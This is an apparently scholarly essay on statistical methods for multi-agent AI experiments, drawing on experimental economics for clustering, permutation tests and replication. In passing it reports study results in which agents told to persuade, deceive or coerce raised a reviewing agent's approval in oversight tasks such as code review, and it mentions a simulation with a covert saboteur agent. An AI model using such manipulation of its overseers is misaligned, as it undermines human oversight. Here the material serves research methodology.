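The default is 20 games per scenario. Exceptions include the personal assistant environment, which has 100 games for Claude models and 50 for GPT models, and the silent clinic teams, which have five. The 95% intervals treat the scenarios as fixed in all but one analysis. The exception is the analysis of why larger teams do worse in the API key environment, where the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Each team size had its own scenarios (ten, eight and seven), so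 the scenario is the right unit for that comparison.

For a claim about new scenarios, there are fewer than 77 independent units. The 24 clinic scenarios are 12 medical situations with two versions of each. Scenarios in the same environment also share their rules, software and scoring. For a claim about shared resources in general, the environment is the safest unit, and there are four. The coordinator did better in all four, but a two-sided sign test on four results can't give a p-value below 0.125 (own calculation).

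The effect of letting agents message each other can change direction between environments. With Opus 5, messaging raised the score from 7% to 30% in the API key environment. In the clinic, it lowered the score from 81.0% to 69.5% in the games played both with and without messaging, perhaps because agents there could already share information through patient notes. Researchers who tested messaging in only one of these environments could have reported a large, highly significant effect in either direction.

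The effect of appointing a team lead also varied between scenarios. A lead improved the API key teams at every team size. In the personal assistant environment, letting only a lead complete the order made almost no difference: 47.4% of previously failed Opus 5 games succeeded under this rule, and 45.5% succeeded when rerun without it. In the hardest merge queue scenario, a lead without further guidance reduced the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%.

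### A recalculation across three environments

The persuasion results from *Inter-Agent Influence* show how much the choice of unit can matter. Smith and colleagues found an average rise in approval of 18.9 points, which combines rises of 16.2 points in data protection review, 27.4 in code review and 10.4 in methodology review. Each of these three figures has a standard error below one point because it comes from thousands of games.

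As a statement about these three environments, the average has a 95% interval that extends about 0.9 points either way (own calculation). To treat the environments as three draws from a population of oversight tasks, the calculation is:

1. The plain average of the three effects is 18.0 points.
2. Their standard deviation is 8.6 points, so the standard error is 8.6/√3, or 5.0.
3. With three observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96.
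4. The interval is 18 ± 21 points.

The table repeats this for the other two kinds of influence (own calculations).

| Instruction | Data protection | Code review | Methodology | Average over oversight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +16.2 | +27.4 | +10.4 | 18 ± 21 |
| Deceive | +36.9 | +31.4 | +13.6 | 27 ± 30 |
| Coerce | −0.7 | +13.9 | +8.6 | 7 ± 18 |

All three intervals include zero, even though persuasion and deception clearly worked in every environment. The intervals are wide mainly because three environments are too few to estimate reliably how much an effect varies between environments. For persuasion, the estimated standard deviation is 8.6 points, but the true value could be anywhere from about 5 to 54 points. If it were 8.6, researchers would need about 14 environments to estimate the average effect to within 5 points (own calculations).

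### The objection that researchers choose their environments

Smith and colleagues chose realistic oversight tasks rather than drawing environments at random from a defined population, and they designed the requests so that the reviewing agent would usually reject them at baseline. The 95% confidence level of the interval 18 ± 21 therefore has no strict meaning. A critic could add that averaging over "oversight tasks" makes no sense if people care specifically about code review.

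This objection is correct, but it doesn't make the narrow interval valid for new environments. The 0.9 points describe only the three environments Smith and colleagues tested, however they chose them. If the environments are not a sample, no standard error supports a claim about a fourth. The case for generalising has to rest on something else, such as an explanation of why persuasion works and a reason to expect the same conditions in the new setting. Smith and colleagues similarly conclude that capabilities don't transfer reliably between contexts, and that researchers should choose environments to represent the deployment they are worried about.

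Even so, the wide interval is a useful rough guide to how uncertain the average would be in the favorable case where the environments were a random sample. Choosing environments deliberately can also bias the results in one direction. Paliskara and colleagues, for example, screened their clinic scenarios during development so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time. They had a good reason, since they wanted to measure coordination rather than task difficulty. But keeping scenarios in which the coordinator does well may also inflate its advantage over teams, and a random-effects interval doesn't correct for that.

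Researchers can sometimes create a population to sample from. Paliskara and colleagues used a language model pipeline to vary the jobs, priorities, team sizes and budgets in the API key scenarios. If researchers draw such settings at random, they can treat the scenarios as random and generalise to all the scenarios the pipeline could produce. However, drawing more scenarios can't show whether they resemble real computing clusters.

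Some claims don't need any of this. A developer who uses agents for only one task, for example, can treat that task as fixed.

### Models as units

Studies of several models often report a trend, for example that more capable models behave worse in teams. A trend across five models has at most five observations, however many games each model played. If all five models follow the trend perfectly, the two-sided p-value of a rank test is 2/120, or 0.017. If two adjacent models swap places, it rises to 0.08. With four models, even a perfect trend gives 0.08 (own calculations).

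Models that resemble each other provide fewer independent observations. The five models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested on the sepsis task all come from Anthropic, so they amount to one observation for a claim about AI developers in general. The models in *Worse Together* come from three developers. The 18 pairs that Smith and colleagues tested share only three targets. In the scheduling negotiations, persuasion lowered the persuader's score in five of the six pairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target, and raised it in seven of the other twelve.

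If the effects for any two models had a correlation of 0.5, five models would provide as much information as 1.7 unrelated ones, and no number of models could provide more information than two unrelated ones (own calculation). Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for multi-agent experiments. The closest evidence concerns mistakes on test questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where it would give 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model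 and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Counting those two as separate observations would be close to counting one model twice.

Using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

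These figures partly reflect the questions rather than the models. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so even unrelated models would agree on them more often than if they chose at random. Forecasters' errors are also correlated because they are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Models that make the same mistakes may still respond differently to a group chat or a new instruction. In the clinic, scattering the facts over several calls widened the gap between teams and coordinators by 32 points for GPT-5.6-sol but by only 2 points for Opus 5.

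Shared mistakes matter more directly when one model scores another's behavior. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Testing more models with the same judge doesn't remove this error.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat models as fixed or random. Messing treats them as fixed, because researchers usually choose judge models deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. Treating models as fixed suits a developer deciding whether to release one model, but not a claim about language models in general.

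To generalise an effect to new models or scenarios, researchers also have to let the effect itself vary between them, which statisticians call a random slope. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of six models under two memory conditions, then repeated the analysis with a random intercept for each model. Like the simple mixed model described earlier, this lets models differ in how often they make errors but not in how memory affects them. The z-value of −10.9 for memory therefore still depends on 1,728 trials rather than on six models. With six models, any estimate of how much the effect varies between models will be poor, so it is safer to show the effect for each model separately.

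### New versions and new wordings

Developers replace their models every few months, often before researchers have finished a study. Smith and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in their first four environments and Opus 4.7 in the fifth, because each was the current version at the time. A difference between the fifth environment and the others could therefore come from the environment or the model version.

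Economists face a similar problem with events that occur during an experiment. *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Deeb and de Chaisemartin, 2021) considers a trial that gives cash grants to randomly chosen farmers in each village. It distinguishes the grant's effect given the weather that occurred from its effect net of that weather. Ordinary standard errors are enough for the first effect, but the second requires clustering by village, even though the researchers assigned the grants to individual farmers. This differs from the advice of Abadie and colleagues, who consider only random sampling and random assignment. When Deeb and de Chaisemartin reanalyzed an experiment on rainfall insurance in 37 Indian villages, one of two significant effects was no longer significant after clustering.

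Clustering accounts only for the kinds of events that took place. If no village had a drought, the data can't show whether the grant works in a drought. In a multi-agent experiment that runs for several months, researchers can repeat both arms on each version of a model and check whether the effect changes. An unreleased version, like the drought, is missing from the data, so results from earlier versions are evidence about it only to the extent that successive versions have behaved alike so far.

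Small changes in how a prompt is written can matter as much as a change of model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told the agent, in plain prose, a bulleted list or a table, that it was strategic and wanted to maximize its payoff. With 30 games per format, changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by one point.

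Other studies have found that wording has almost no effect. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge accounted for 44%. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. These benchmarks score single answers, whereas in a repeated game each move influences the next, so a small initial difference can grow. This can't be the whole explanation, because wording affected two models differently in the same game. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test robustness separately for each claim and each model.

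In the running example, all 20 games use the same wording of the instructions, so together they are one observation of how agents behave under instructions of that kind. Researchers can write several versions of the instructions and use each in both arms. Differences between wordings then largely cancel, as differences between scenarios do in a paired design.

This doesn't work when the treatment is a piece of text, such as an instruction to persuade. To make a claim about such instructions in general, researchers need to test several versions and treat each version as the independent unit. Paliskara and colleagues came close to this in the clinic, where they tried three sets of extra instructions for the teams. With Opus 5, all three raised the success rate to between 93.8% and 95.4%. With Sonnet 5, the success rate was 91.8% with one set and 82.9% with another that differed in a single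 rule.

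## How experimental economics analyses interacting groups

For decades, economists have studied markets, auctions and bargaining in laboratory experiments with small numbers of interacting groups. Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, name small samples and dependence between subjects as the two common obstacles to statistical inference in their field. Multi-agent AI experiments have both problems, so their designers can borrow the economists' methods and learn from the economists' disagreements.

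### A laboratory session

A session is one sitting in which a group of people, often around 16, take part in an experiment together. They read instructions, play a game for perhaps 10 to 30 rounds, and earn money that depends on everyone's choices. Researchers repeat the game so subjects can learn how it works. All subjects in a session usually belong to the same arm, so a session corresponds to a game in the running example.

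Researchers also decide who plays with whom:

- Fixed partners stay together for the whole session, so they can build reputations and punish each other.
- With random rematching, each subject plays someone drawn at random from the session in every round.
- With perfect-stranger matching, no two subjects meet twice.
- In a turnpike design, subjects form two facing rows, and one row moves along by a seat after each round. No subject's choices can affect a future partner, even through other people.

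Rematching weakens the strategic tie between any two subjects but spreads dependence across the session. If one subject is generous in round 1, her partner may be more generous to someone else in round 2. A turnpike design doesn't remove this dependence completely. Fréchette (2012) points out in *Session-effects in the laboratory* that subjects can still imitate what they have seen or change their beliefs about how people play.

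Researchers divide a session into closed groups, called matching groups, and rematch subjects only within them, so choices in one group can't affect another.

### 24 subjects in one group or three

Suppose researchers run four sessions per arm, with 24 subjects in each session. They can rematch subjects across the whole session or only within three matching groups of eight. The table compares the two designs for a yes-or-no outcome with rates near 50%, measured once per subject (own calculations).

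| | One group of 24 | Three groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Independent units per arm | 4 | 12 |
| Possible divisions in a permutation test | 70 | 2,704,156 |
| Minimum detectable effect if ρ is 0.1 in both designs | 44 points | 28 points |
| Minimum detectable effect if ρ is 0.03 in the large group and 0.1 in the small ones | 32 points | 28 points |
| Chance that a subject never meets the same partner twice in ten rounds | 10% | 0% |

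The correlation ρ may well be lower in the large group, because each subject meets a smaller share of the others. With the values in the fourth row, both designs have the same standard error. The small-group design still has more power because its 24 units give the t-test 22 degrees of freedom instead of six.

A drawback of the smaller groups is that they can change how subjects behave. Fréchette simulated subjects who choose between options A and B and prefer B only if they expect more than 60% of the others to choose it. After the first round, they base this expectation on their past partners' choices. In every version, 40% start with B. By round 10, nobody chooses B in a very large population, compared with 2% in sessions of 16 and 17% when each session consists of four groups of four. In a small group, a few early choices of B can be enough to keep some subjects choosing it.

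Matching groups are independent units only if the session itself has no effect, because groups in the same session share a room, an experimenter and a time of day. If these shared conditions make their averages correlate at 0.2, a t-test that treats the 12 groups per arm as independent has a false positive rate of about 10% (own calculation).

### Two kinds of session effect

Fréchette defines a session effect as a correlation between subjects in the same session that remains after researchers control for everything relevant they know about. He calls the effect static if its cause stays constant during the session and dynamic if it develops from what happens in the session.

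In 1991, Van Huyck and colleagues found a strong dynamic effect in the median game. Subjects chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and their earnings depended on that number and the group's median. The first-round median differed between sessions, but in all 12 sessions it remained the median for all ten rounds. In 11 of the sessions, every subject was choosing that number by round 10. Such a session provides little more than one observation, however many subjects take part.

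Experimenters can cause static effects. When Roth and colleagues compared bargaining in four countries, a different person ran the sessions in each foreign country. To check whether this mattered, each experimenter also ran sessions in the United States, and the researchers found no difference between experimenters there. According to Fréchette, credible and large static effects are hard to find, except for obvious ones that a good design should address directly.

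Many economists average the data by session and compare the averages, but Fréchette shows that these averages aren't always independent. Suppose subjects bid more whenever a tall assistant runs the session, and the researchers don't know it. The averages of all the sessions he runs will then be alike. If he runs two of the four sessions in each arm, his effect cancels out of the comparison between arms but adds variation within each arm. If he runs every session in one arm and none in the other, no statistical test can separate his effect from the treatment's.

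Fréchette also disputes that averaging is always conservative. In an invented example, each arm has three sessions of two observations: (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) in one arm, and (4, 10), (5, 11) and (6, 12) in the other. The session averages are 4, 5 and 6 in the first arm and 7, 8 and 9 in the second. A rank test, which uses only the order of the averages, gives a p-value of 0.10, while a t-test on all 12 observations gives 0.16 (own calculations). The example shows only that the two tests can disagree, because a conservative method rarely produces false positives over many experiments but can still give the smaller p-value in one of them.

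Averaging loses less power than one of Fréchette's other examples suggests. With four sessions per arm, 16 subjects per session and ten repetitions, there are 1,280 observations but only eight session averages. Fréchette calculates that the difference between the arms must be more than 15 times as large to be significant in a test on the averages as in a test on the single observations. For simplicity, he assumes that session averages vary as much as single observations. This happens only if everyone in a session behaves identically, and then the test on 1,280 observations is invalid anyway. If the observations were independent, the difference would have to be only about 25% larger (own calculation).

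### What Fréchette's simulations found

An earlier working paper, Fréchette (2006), *Session Effects in the Laboratory*, tested the methods on simulated auctions. Each experiment had four sessions per arm. In each session, 16 bidders played 30 rounds in randomly rematched groups of four. The table shows how often each method found a treatment effect at the 5% level when there was none. Each row is based on 1,000 simulated experiments.

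| Source of dependence | No clustering | Clustering by subject | Clustering by session | Rank test on session averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Lasting differences between subjects | 48% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Responses to others' earlier bids | 14% | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| A shift shared by the whole session | 80% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| All three | 83% | 52% | 8% | 7% |

Clustering by subject works when subjects differ but don't affect each other. It fails badly when a whole session shifts together, because it treats 16 bidders with a common influence as 16 independent observations. Both session-level methods stay close to 5% in every row. Fréchette concluded that researchers don't need to use session averages, since clustering by session performs about as well and lets them include details of individual subjects.

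The paper also reports that the session-level methods missed a real effect in up to 89% of experiments. That figure is hard to reconcile with the printed equations, in which the treatment changes bids by 12 units and the shared shifts are typically less than one unit. The false positive rates don't conflict with the equations in this way.

In these simulations, the shared shifts were random and unrelated to the treatment. Clustering by session can't correct for a shift that is related to the treatment, such as one caused by an assistant who runs only one arm. The later article also warns that the properties of clustered standard errors are poorly understood with the small number of sessions typical of laboratory experiments.

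### Kim's case against clustering by session

Economists don't agree on at what level to cluster standard errors. Kim (2022), *Clustering standard errors at the "session" level*, found that 40 of 322 laboratory papers in the journal *Experimental Economics* clustered by participant and 34 by session.

Kim argues that researchers should rarely cluster by session. Clustering doesn't remove differences caused by a noisy room or an unusual group of subjects, so researchers should randomize or balance the sessions and keep their conditions the same. When subjects make the same decision repeatedly, the design makes each subject's decisions similar to one another, so researchers should cluster by subject. Random rematching, by contrast, is meant to weaken the links between subjects. Kim accepts session clustering when an experiment is designed to create strong positive interaction, as in some market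 experiments.

He illustrates the danger with invented data from two sessions per arm, each with six subjects who make ten choices. The treatment appears to raise choices by 2.6 units. The t-statistic is 0.63 when clustered by subject but 4.43 when clustered by session, because the two sessions in each arm happen to have similar averages. The session-clustered figure is misleading because it comes from applying a large-sample formula to only four sessions. A t-test on the four session averages, with two degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.07, and a permutation test on two sessions against two can't give one below 0.33 (own calculations).

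Kim's simulations support the same explanation. Each simulated session had 18 subjects in randomly rematched groups of three, with no treatment effect. Subjects tended to repeat their own previous choice, and in some versions they also responded to their group's previous average. The table gives false positive rates at the 5% level for different numbers of sessions, with each rate based on 1,000 simulated experiments.

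| Response to others' choices | 4 sessions per arm, by session | 4 sessions per arm, by subject | 8 sessions per arm, by session | 8 sessions per arm, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move away from them | 8.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| Ignore them | 10.3% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Move toward them | 10.0% | 13.0% | 6.8% | 13.1% |

Clustering by session gives too many false positives with four sessions per arm, but the rate is much closer to 5% with eight. Clustering by subject gives too many false positives when subjects imitate each other, and running more sessions doesn't help. Researchers can correct for a small number of sessions with a t-test on averages or the other methods for few games, but none of these methods corrects for clustering by too small a unit.

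Kim is right when subjects receive no information about each other and conditions are the same in every session. Clustering by subject is then correct, and clustering by session needlessly reduces precision. He is also right that clustering by session doesn't fix a badly balanced experiment. But his argument from the researchers' intention is unconvincing, because subjects can imitate each other even if the researchers didn't intend it. Agents that read each other's messages are more like the imitating subjects in the last row than the independent ones, which is another reason to cluster by game in the running example.

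Kim also warns about very small sessions. In ten rounds of random pairing, a subject has a 28% chance of never meeting the same partner twice in a session of 40, compared with 2% in a session of 16. Splitting sessions to gain independent units can therefore defeat the purpose of rematching.

### Permutation tests on session averages

Holt and Sullivan recommend permutation tests because economists often have too few sessions to check whether their averages follow a normal distribution. Their example is an experiment by Caginalp and colleagues on price bubbles, in which traders started with either more cash or more shares. The average prices were $3.43, $3.73 and $3.97 in the three cash-rich sessions, and $3.03, $3.32, $2.55 and $3.06 in the four share-rich sessions. Every cash-rich average is higher than every share-rich one. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven sessions into groups of three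 and four, only two are at least as extreme as the actual division, including the actual one, so the two-sided p-value is 0.057. A t-test gives 0.025 but assumes a normal distribution, which can't be checked with only seven sessions.

Many economists use the Mann–Whitney test, which is a permutation test on ranks. Holt and Sullivan argue that it became popular because researchers could look up its critical values in printed tables, and that computers have removed this advantage. Ranks discard information about how large the differences are. In another market experiment with six sessions per arm, a permutation test on peak prices gave a p-value of 0.039 using the prices themselves and 0.093 using their ranks.

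A test on the original values doesn't always give a smaller p-value than a test on ranks. In a contest experiment with four observations per arm, the p-value was 0.40 with the original values and 0.20 with ranks. Researchers who try both and report the smaller p-value are running two tests. Ranks are preferable when a technical fault might produce an extreme value, for example if an agent gets stuck and repeats the same action thousands of times.

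A permutation test can also produce a confidence interval. Researchers add a constant to every result in one arm and repeat the test with different constants. The interval is the range of constants for which the test isn't significant. For the bubble experiment, the 90% interval for the price difference runs from $0.24 to $1.18, slightly wider than the t-test's.

When the same group of subjects plays under both conditions, researchers calculate one difference per group and permute the signs of these differences. Davis and Holt ran six such sessions, and prices were higher with market power than without it in all six. Two of the 64 possible sign patterns are that extreme, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.031.

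### Young's reanalysis of 53 papers

In *Channeling Fisher*, Young (2019) applied randomization (permutation) tests to the published regressions in 53 experimental papers from the journals of the American Economic Association. In the average paper, Young found 13% fewer treatment effects significant at the 5% level and 22% fewer at the 1% level. When Young tested all the effects in a table together, the reductions were 33% and 49%.

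The accepted manuscript, Young (2018), classifies 14 of the papers as laboratory experiments and 39 as field experiments. Most of the discrepancy came from regressions with high leverage, where a few observations or clusters largely determine the estimate. Leverage often rises when researchers divide the sample into subgroups or let the treatment effect vary with subjects' characteristics. Among papers with both first and later results tables, the first tables kept about 97% of their significant results at the 5% level. The usual methods and randomization tests mostly agree for a simple comparison of two equally large arms with enough independent units.

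Twelve papers, eight of them on laboratory experiments, applied the treatment to groups such as sessions but didn't consistently cluster at that level, so pseudoreplication occurs in leading economics journals too. In his main analysis, Young gave these researchers the benefit of the doubt and also ignored the grouping. When he accounted for it in both the conventional and the randomization tests, 19% of the effects that were conventionally significant at the 1% level had a randomization p-value above 0.10 in the average paper, compared with none when he ignored it.

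In Young's February 2016 draft, a test that combined every regression in a paper found evidence of any treatment effect in only 25 to 50% of the papers. In his September 2016 draft, the range was 40 to 50%. The published abstract doesn't include this test, so it doesn't support the statement that half of economics experiments found no treatment effect.

Simonsohn (2021, *Hyping Fisher*) objected that Young compared randomization tests with a poor default setting in the statistical program Stata. When he repeated Young's simulations with a standard error designed for smaller samples, the advantage of randomization tests disappeared. He also questioned Young's finding that 35% of the results significant at the 1% level could lose their significance if a single observation or cluster were removed. In simulated data with 50 observations per arm and no outliers, 41% of such results could lose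 their significance in this way.

Simonsohn didn't reanalyze the 53 papers, so his results don't show how many of their findings would remain significant with better standard errors. He considers randomization tests unnecessary for most experiments but makes an exception for samples of about five or fewer. Laboratory experiments often have that few sessions per arm, so his objection doesn't weaken Holt and Sullivan's case much.

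### Many treatments and many outcomes

Economists also test several hypotheses in one experiment. List, Shaikh and Xu (2019), in *Multiple hypothesis testing in experimental economics*, explain that this happens when an experiment has several outcomes, several subgroups of subjects or several treatments. Their bootstrap procedure builds on work by Romano and Wolf and controls the family-wise error rate across all of these together. It is also balanced, meaning that each true hypothesis of no effect has about the same chance of being wrongly rejected.

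The procedure gains further power when researchers compare several treatments with each other. In an experiment with arms A, B and C, once a test has shown that A and B differ, C can't be the same as both, so at most one of the two remaining hypotheses of no difference can be true. Researchers can then test each at the 5% threshold, whereas Holm's method would require the smaller of the two remaining p-values to be below 0.025.

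List and colleagues applied the procedure to an experiment by Karlan and List (2007) on how matching grants affect charitable giving. A matching grant is a large donor's promise to add money to each gift. Karlan and List wrote to about 50,000 previous donors and varied the size of the match, its maximum total and the suggested gift. The main findings largely held after the correction.

This example suits the bootstrap because it has thousands of donors who each decide separately. The procedure's guarantees hold only approximately, in large samples, and assume that researchers assign individual units by simple random sampling. With ten games per arm, the Westfall–Young method of shuffling whole games is safer.

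### Power and replication

Fréchette says that laboratory experiments commonly have four sessions per treatment. With that number, a t-test on session averages has 80% power only if the effect is at least 2.4 times the standard deviation of those averages. If the effect equals one standard deviation, the power is about 22% (own calculations).

Replications suggest that published effects are often too large. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer et al., 2016) reports replications of 18 experiments from two leading journals. Each replication had at least 90% power to detect an effect of the original size. Eleven replications (61%) found a significant effect in the same direction, and the average effect across all 18 was about two thirds as large as the original.

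Exaggerated published effects alone could produce a success rate like this. If every true effect were two thirds of the published one, a replication planned for 90% power would have only about 58% power (own calculation).

### Human subjects and copies of a model

The economists' main tools also work for AI agents. If agents carry memories from one partner to the next, researchers can divide them into matching groups to get several independent units. A model update is a static effect, and researchers can balance it across the arms as they would a change of experimenter.

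The table shows where the comparison breaks down.

| | Human subjects | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| What another session or game adds | New people and a new interaction | A new interaction |
| Differences between participants at the start | Many, and random assignment balances them on average | None, unless the researchers create them |
| Playing in both arms | Experience from one arm can affect the other | Researchers can start both arms from the same saved state |
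| Meeting a partner with no shared history | Limited by the number of people in the session | Always possible with a fresh copy |
| Main limit on general conclusions | Who takes part | How many different models take part |

People remember earlier rounds, so economists use perfect-stranger and turnpike designs, but these can only reduce the resulting dependence between matches. An AI researcher can remove it by starting every match with fresh copies of both agents, which makes matching groups unnecessary. This works only for questions about first encounters. To study how norms or collusion develop in a population, researchers have to let the agents remember earlier matches, which makes the matches dependent again.

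Results may also vary less between groups of identical copies of a model than between groups of people, where one group may cooperate more than another because it happens to contain more cooperative people. Fewer games may therefore be enough to measure an effect in that model. But groups of identical agents can still diverge after random differences in their first messages, much as the sessions of the median game did after the first round.

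All copies of a model share one set of weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. If researchers run 1,000 games with eight copies each, they have 8,000 agent records and 1,000 independent games, but only one model. The closest human equivalent is one person who plays every role in 1,000 games and forgets each game before the next. Such an experiment could measure that person's behavior very precisely, but it would not show how other people behave.

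In a human experiment, each new group contains new people, so the variation between groups includes differences between people. Researchers can therefore use the standard error to draw conclusions about the population the subjects came from. When the agents are all copies of one model, the variation between games doesn't include any differences between models.

Clustering by model can't fix this problem when there is only one model. Kim notes that if all the data are in one cluster, the clustered variance is zero because the residuals cancel out. The formula would then imply perfect certainty, even though the data contain no information about differences between models.

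Giving the copies different personalities in their instructions makes them less alike, but researchers are then sampling instructions rather than models. Replication with the same weights has a similar limit. When economists repeat an experiment, they recruit new people, so they test both whether the first result was due to chance and whether it holds for another group. Repeating a multi-agent experiment with the same weights is much cheaper and can reveal a chance result or a coding error, but only a replication with other models can show whether they behave the same way.

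## Current practice and a standard for analysis

Researchers who run multi-agent experiments have not agreed on how often to repeat a game or what to count as one observation. The table compares eleven studies from 2025 and 2026, two of which simulate larger populations than most experiments do. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) models a Reddit-like technology forum. *HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulates a company of 100 employees, one of whom secretly works against it.

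The eleven studies are not a representative sample. The selection favors studies that state clearly how often they repeated each condition and includes several because they show good practice, so it probably makes the field look better than it is. The table lists a correction or a preregistration (a plan of hypotheses and analyses recorded before data collection) only where a study is known to have one, so a missing entry doesn't prove that there was none.

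| Study | Repetitions per cell | Unit of analysis | Tests and correction | Preregistration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 100 games per arm in each scenario | Game | 3, 12 and 216 tests, Bonferroni at each level | – |
| *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* | 12 or 24 groups | Matched group | 10 planned comparisons of five models, Holm | Internal plan, not public |
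| Han and colleagues | 40 pairs | Pair of agents | 2 main tests for each of 5 models | – |
| Gringras | About 630 answers | Answer to a benchmark question | 3 software setups against direct prompting | Public |
| Ye and colleagues | 30 runs | Run | Pairwise tests between prompt formats | – |
| Tomašević and colleagues | 30 simulations | Simulation | 99% intervals | – |
| Ferrel | 20 runs | One agent per run | 5 hypotheses | Plan frozen before the first run |
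| Srinivasan and colleagues | About 30 runs | Run | 120 comparisons on the sepsis task | – |
| Paliskara and colleagues | 20 games per scenario | Game | 95% intervals | – |
| Chen | 5 or 10 runs | Run | 95% intervals | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 to 8 runs | Run, but agents for one result | Exact tests on six models | – |

Most of these studies already count games or runs rather than agents. They differ more in how many comparisons they draw from each cell. Srinivasan and colleagues made 120 comparisons on one task with about 30 runs per cell, while the study of shared resources made only ten in its five-model test, with 24 groups per cell.

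The advance plans also differ in how much an outsider can verify. Gringras registered the main study with the Open Science Framework, a public archive that records the date of each entry. Ferrel froze the plan with a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any edit to the file changes the code, so outsiders can check that the plan is still the same, but they can date it only if the researcher published the hash at the time. Ferrel's main result was the opposite of the prediction in the plan, so Ferrel cannot present it as expected.

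### What audits of simulations found

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is a preregistered audit of 576 social simulations with language models, reported in 350 papers. It checked six criteria, such as whether agents have a lasting memory and whether the instructions dictate the result, and found that 91.1% of the simulations failed at least one. This figure reveals little about statistical practice, because the six criteria do not cover the number of runs or the use of confidence intervals.

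Many papers omit details such as the prompts, so the audit could not assess every study on every criterion and reports its compliance rates as upper bounds. In 92.6% of the studies it could assess, the agents responded to each other or to an environment that other agents had changed. Treating individual agents as independent would therefore be doubtful in almost all of these studies.

The audit also repeated five well-known kinds of experiment. The reported effects often vanished or reversed once the design met the six criteria. Running more games would not have exposed the design flaws, because it only measures a flawed design's result more precisely.

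Tomašević and colleagues cite a review in which nearly all simulations of human societies reported a single run, and they compare this to drawing conclusions from one case study. Ye and colleagues add that few such studies check whether a result holds after reasonable changes to the prompts, the memory or the way agents interact. Safety experiments may be better or worse in both respects.

### Four examples of good practice

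For each model, Han and colleagues calculated the range between the highest and lowest of ten cooperation rates, one for each penalty size, and used separate methods to answer two questions about it. The range is positive even if the penalties have no effect. If all ten rates had the same true value and a standard error of 2 points, the range would still average about 6 points (own calculation). A confidence interval for the range that excludes zero is therefore not evidence of an effect.

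The study measured the precision of the range with a bootstrap that resampled whole pairs of agents 1,500 times. To test whether the range was larger than chance would produce, the study shuffled the penalty levels among whole pairs 2,000 times and recalculated the range each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest range, 8.1 points, with a p-value of 0.0025. Grok 4.20 had a range of 63.6 points and a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow. The study also ran a regression-based test for each model. All ten results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction (own calculation).

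Their treatment of failures is also worth copying. When a model gave an unreadable answer three times in a row, the software recorded a defection. The researchers capped such cases at 2% of decisions in each collection run. They therefore knew the direction of the error and its maximum size.

The study of shared resources shows why a group's outcome can matter more than its members' choices. In one experiment, nine agents each had a job to finish and simultaneously chose between two servers. One server could complete six jobs and the other could complete two. Each agent also saw a number but was not told to use it. In one arm, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each agent saw a different one.

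OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sent almost the same number of requests to the larger server in both arms (160 and 158 of 216), so a comparison of individual choices would have missed the effect on jobs completed. Groups with a shared number completed an average of 5.12 of the eight possible jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. Nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, but no group with a shared number did.

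The paper compares matched groups using an exact sign-flip test on their differences, then applies Holm's method. In its five-model test, telling agents that a failed server had worked again raised Sol's average from 2.12 completed jobs to 6.00. The adjusted p-value was 0.0000012, the smallest possible with 24 matched groups and ten comparisons (own calculation). With the same information, the average for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell by 1.00. The bootstrap interval for that fall excluded zero, but the adjusted p-value was 0.31. The paper calls its bootstrap intervals descriptive and bases its conclusions on the planned test.

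Behavior also changed between dates. With the same prompts and without that information, one model sent 27% of its requests to the recovered server in one round of data collection and 52% in another. The researchers therefore collected new data for both arms each time instead of reusing an old control group. But the paper publishes only aggregate data, so other researchers cannot redo the analysis group by group.

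Tomašević and colleagues ran 30 separate simulations of a month on Voat, a Reddit-like forum, and compared them with 30 real months. They had set the simulation's parameters using ten other months, which kept the tuning data separate from the test data. Repetition matters because the number of users in those ten months ranged from 385 to 721, so a single simulation could match one real month and miss another by hundreds of users.

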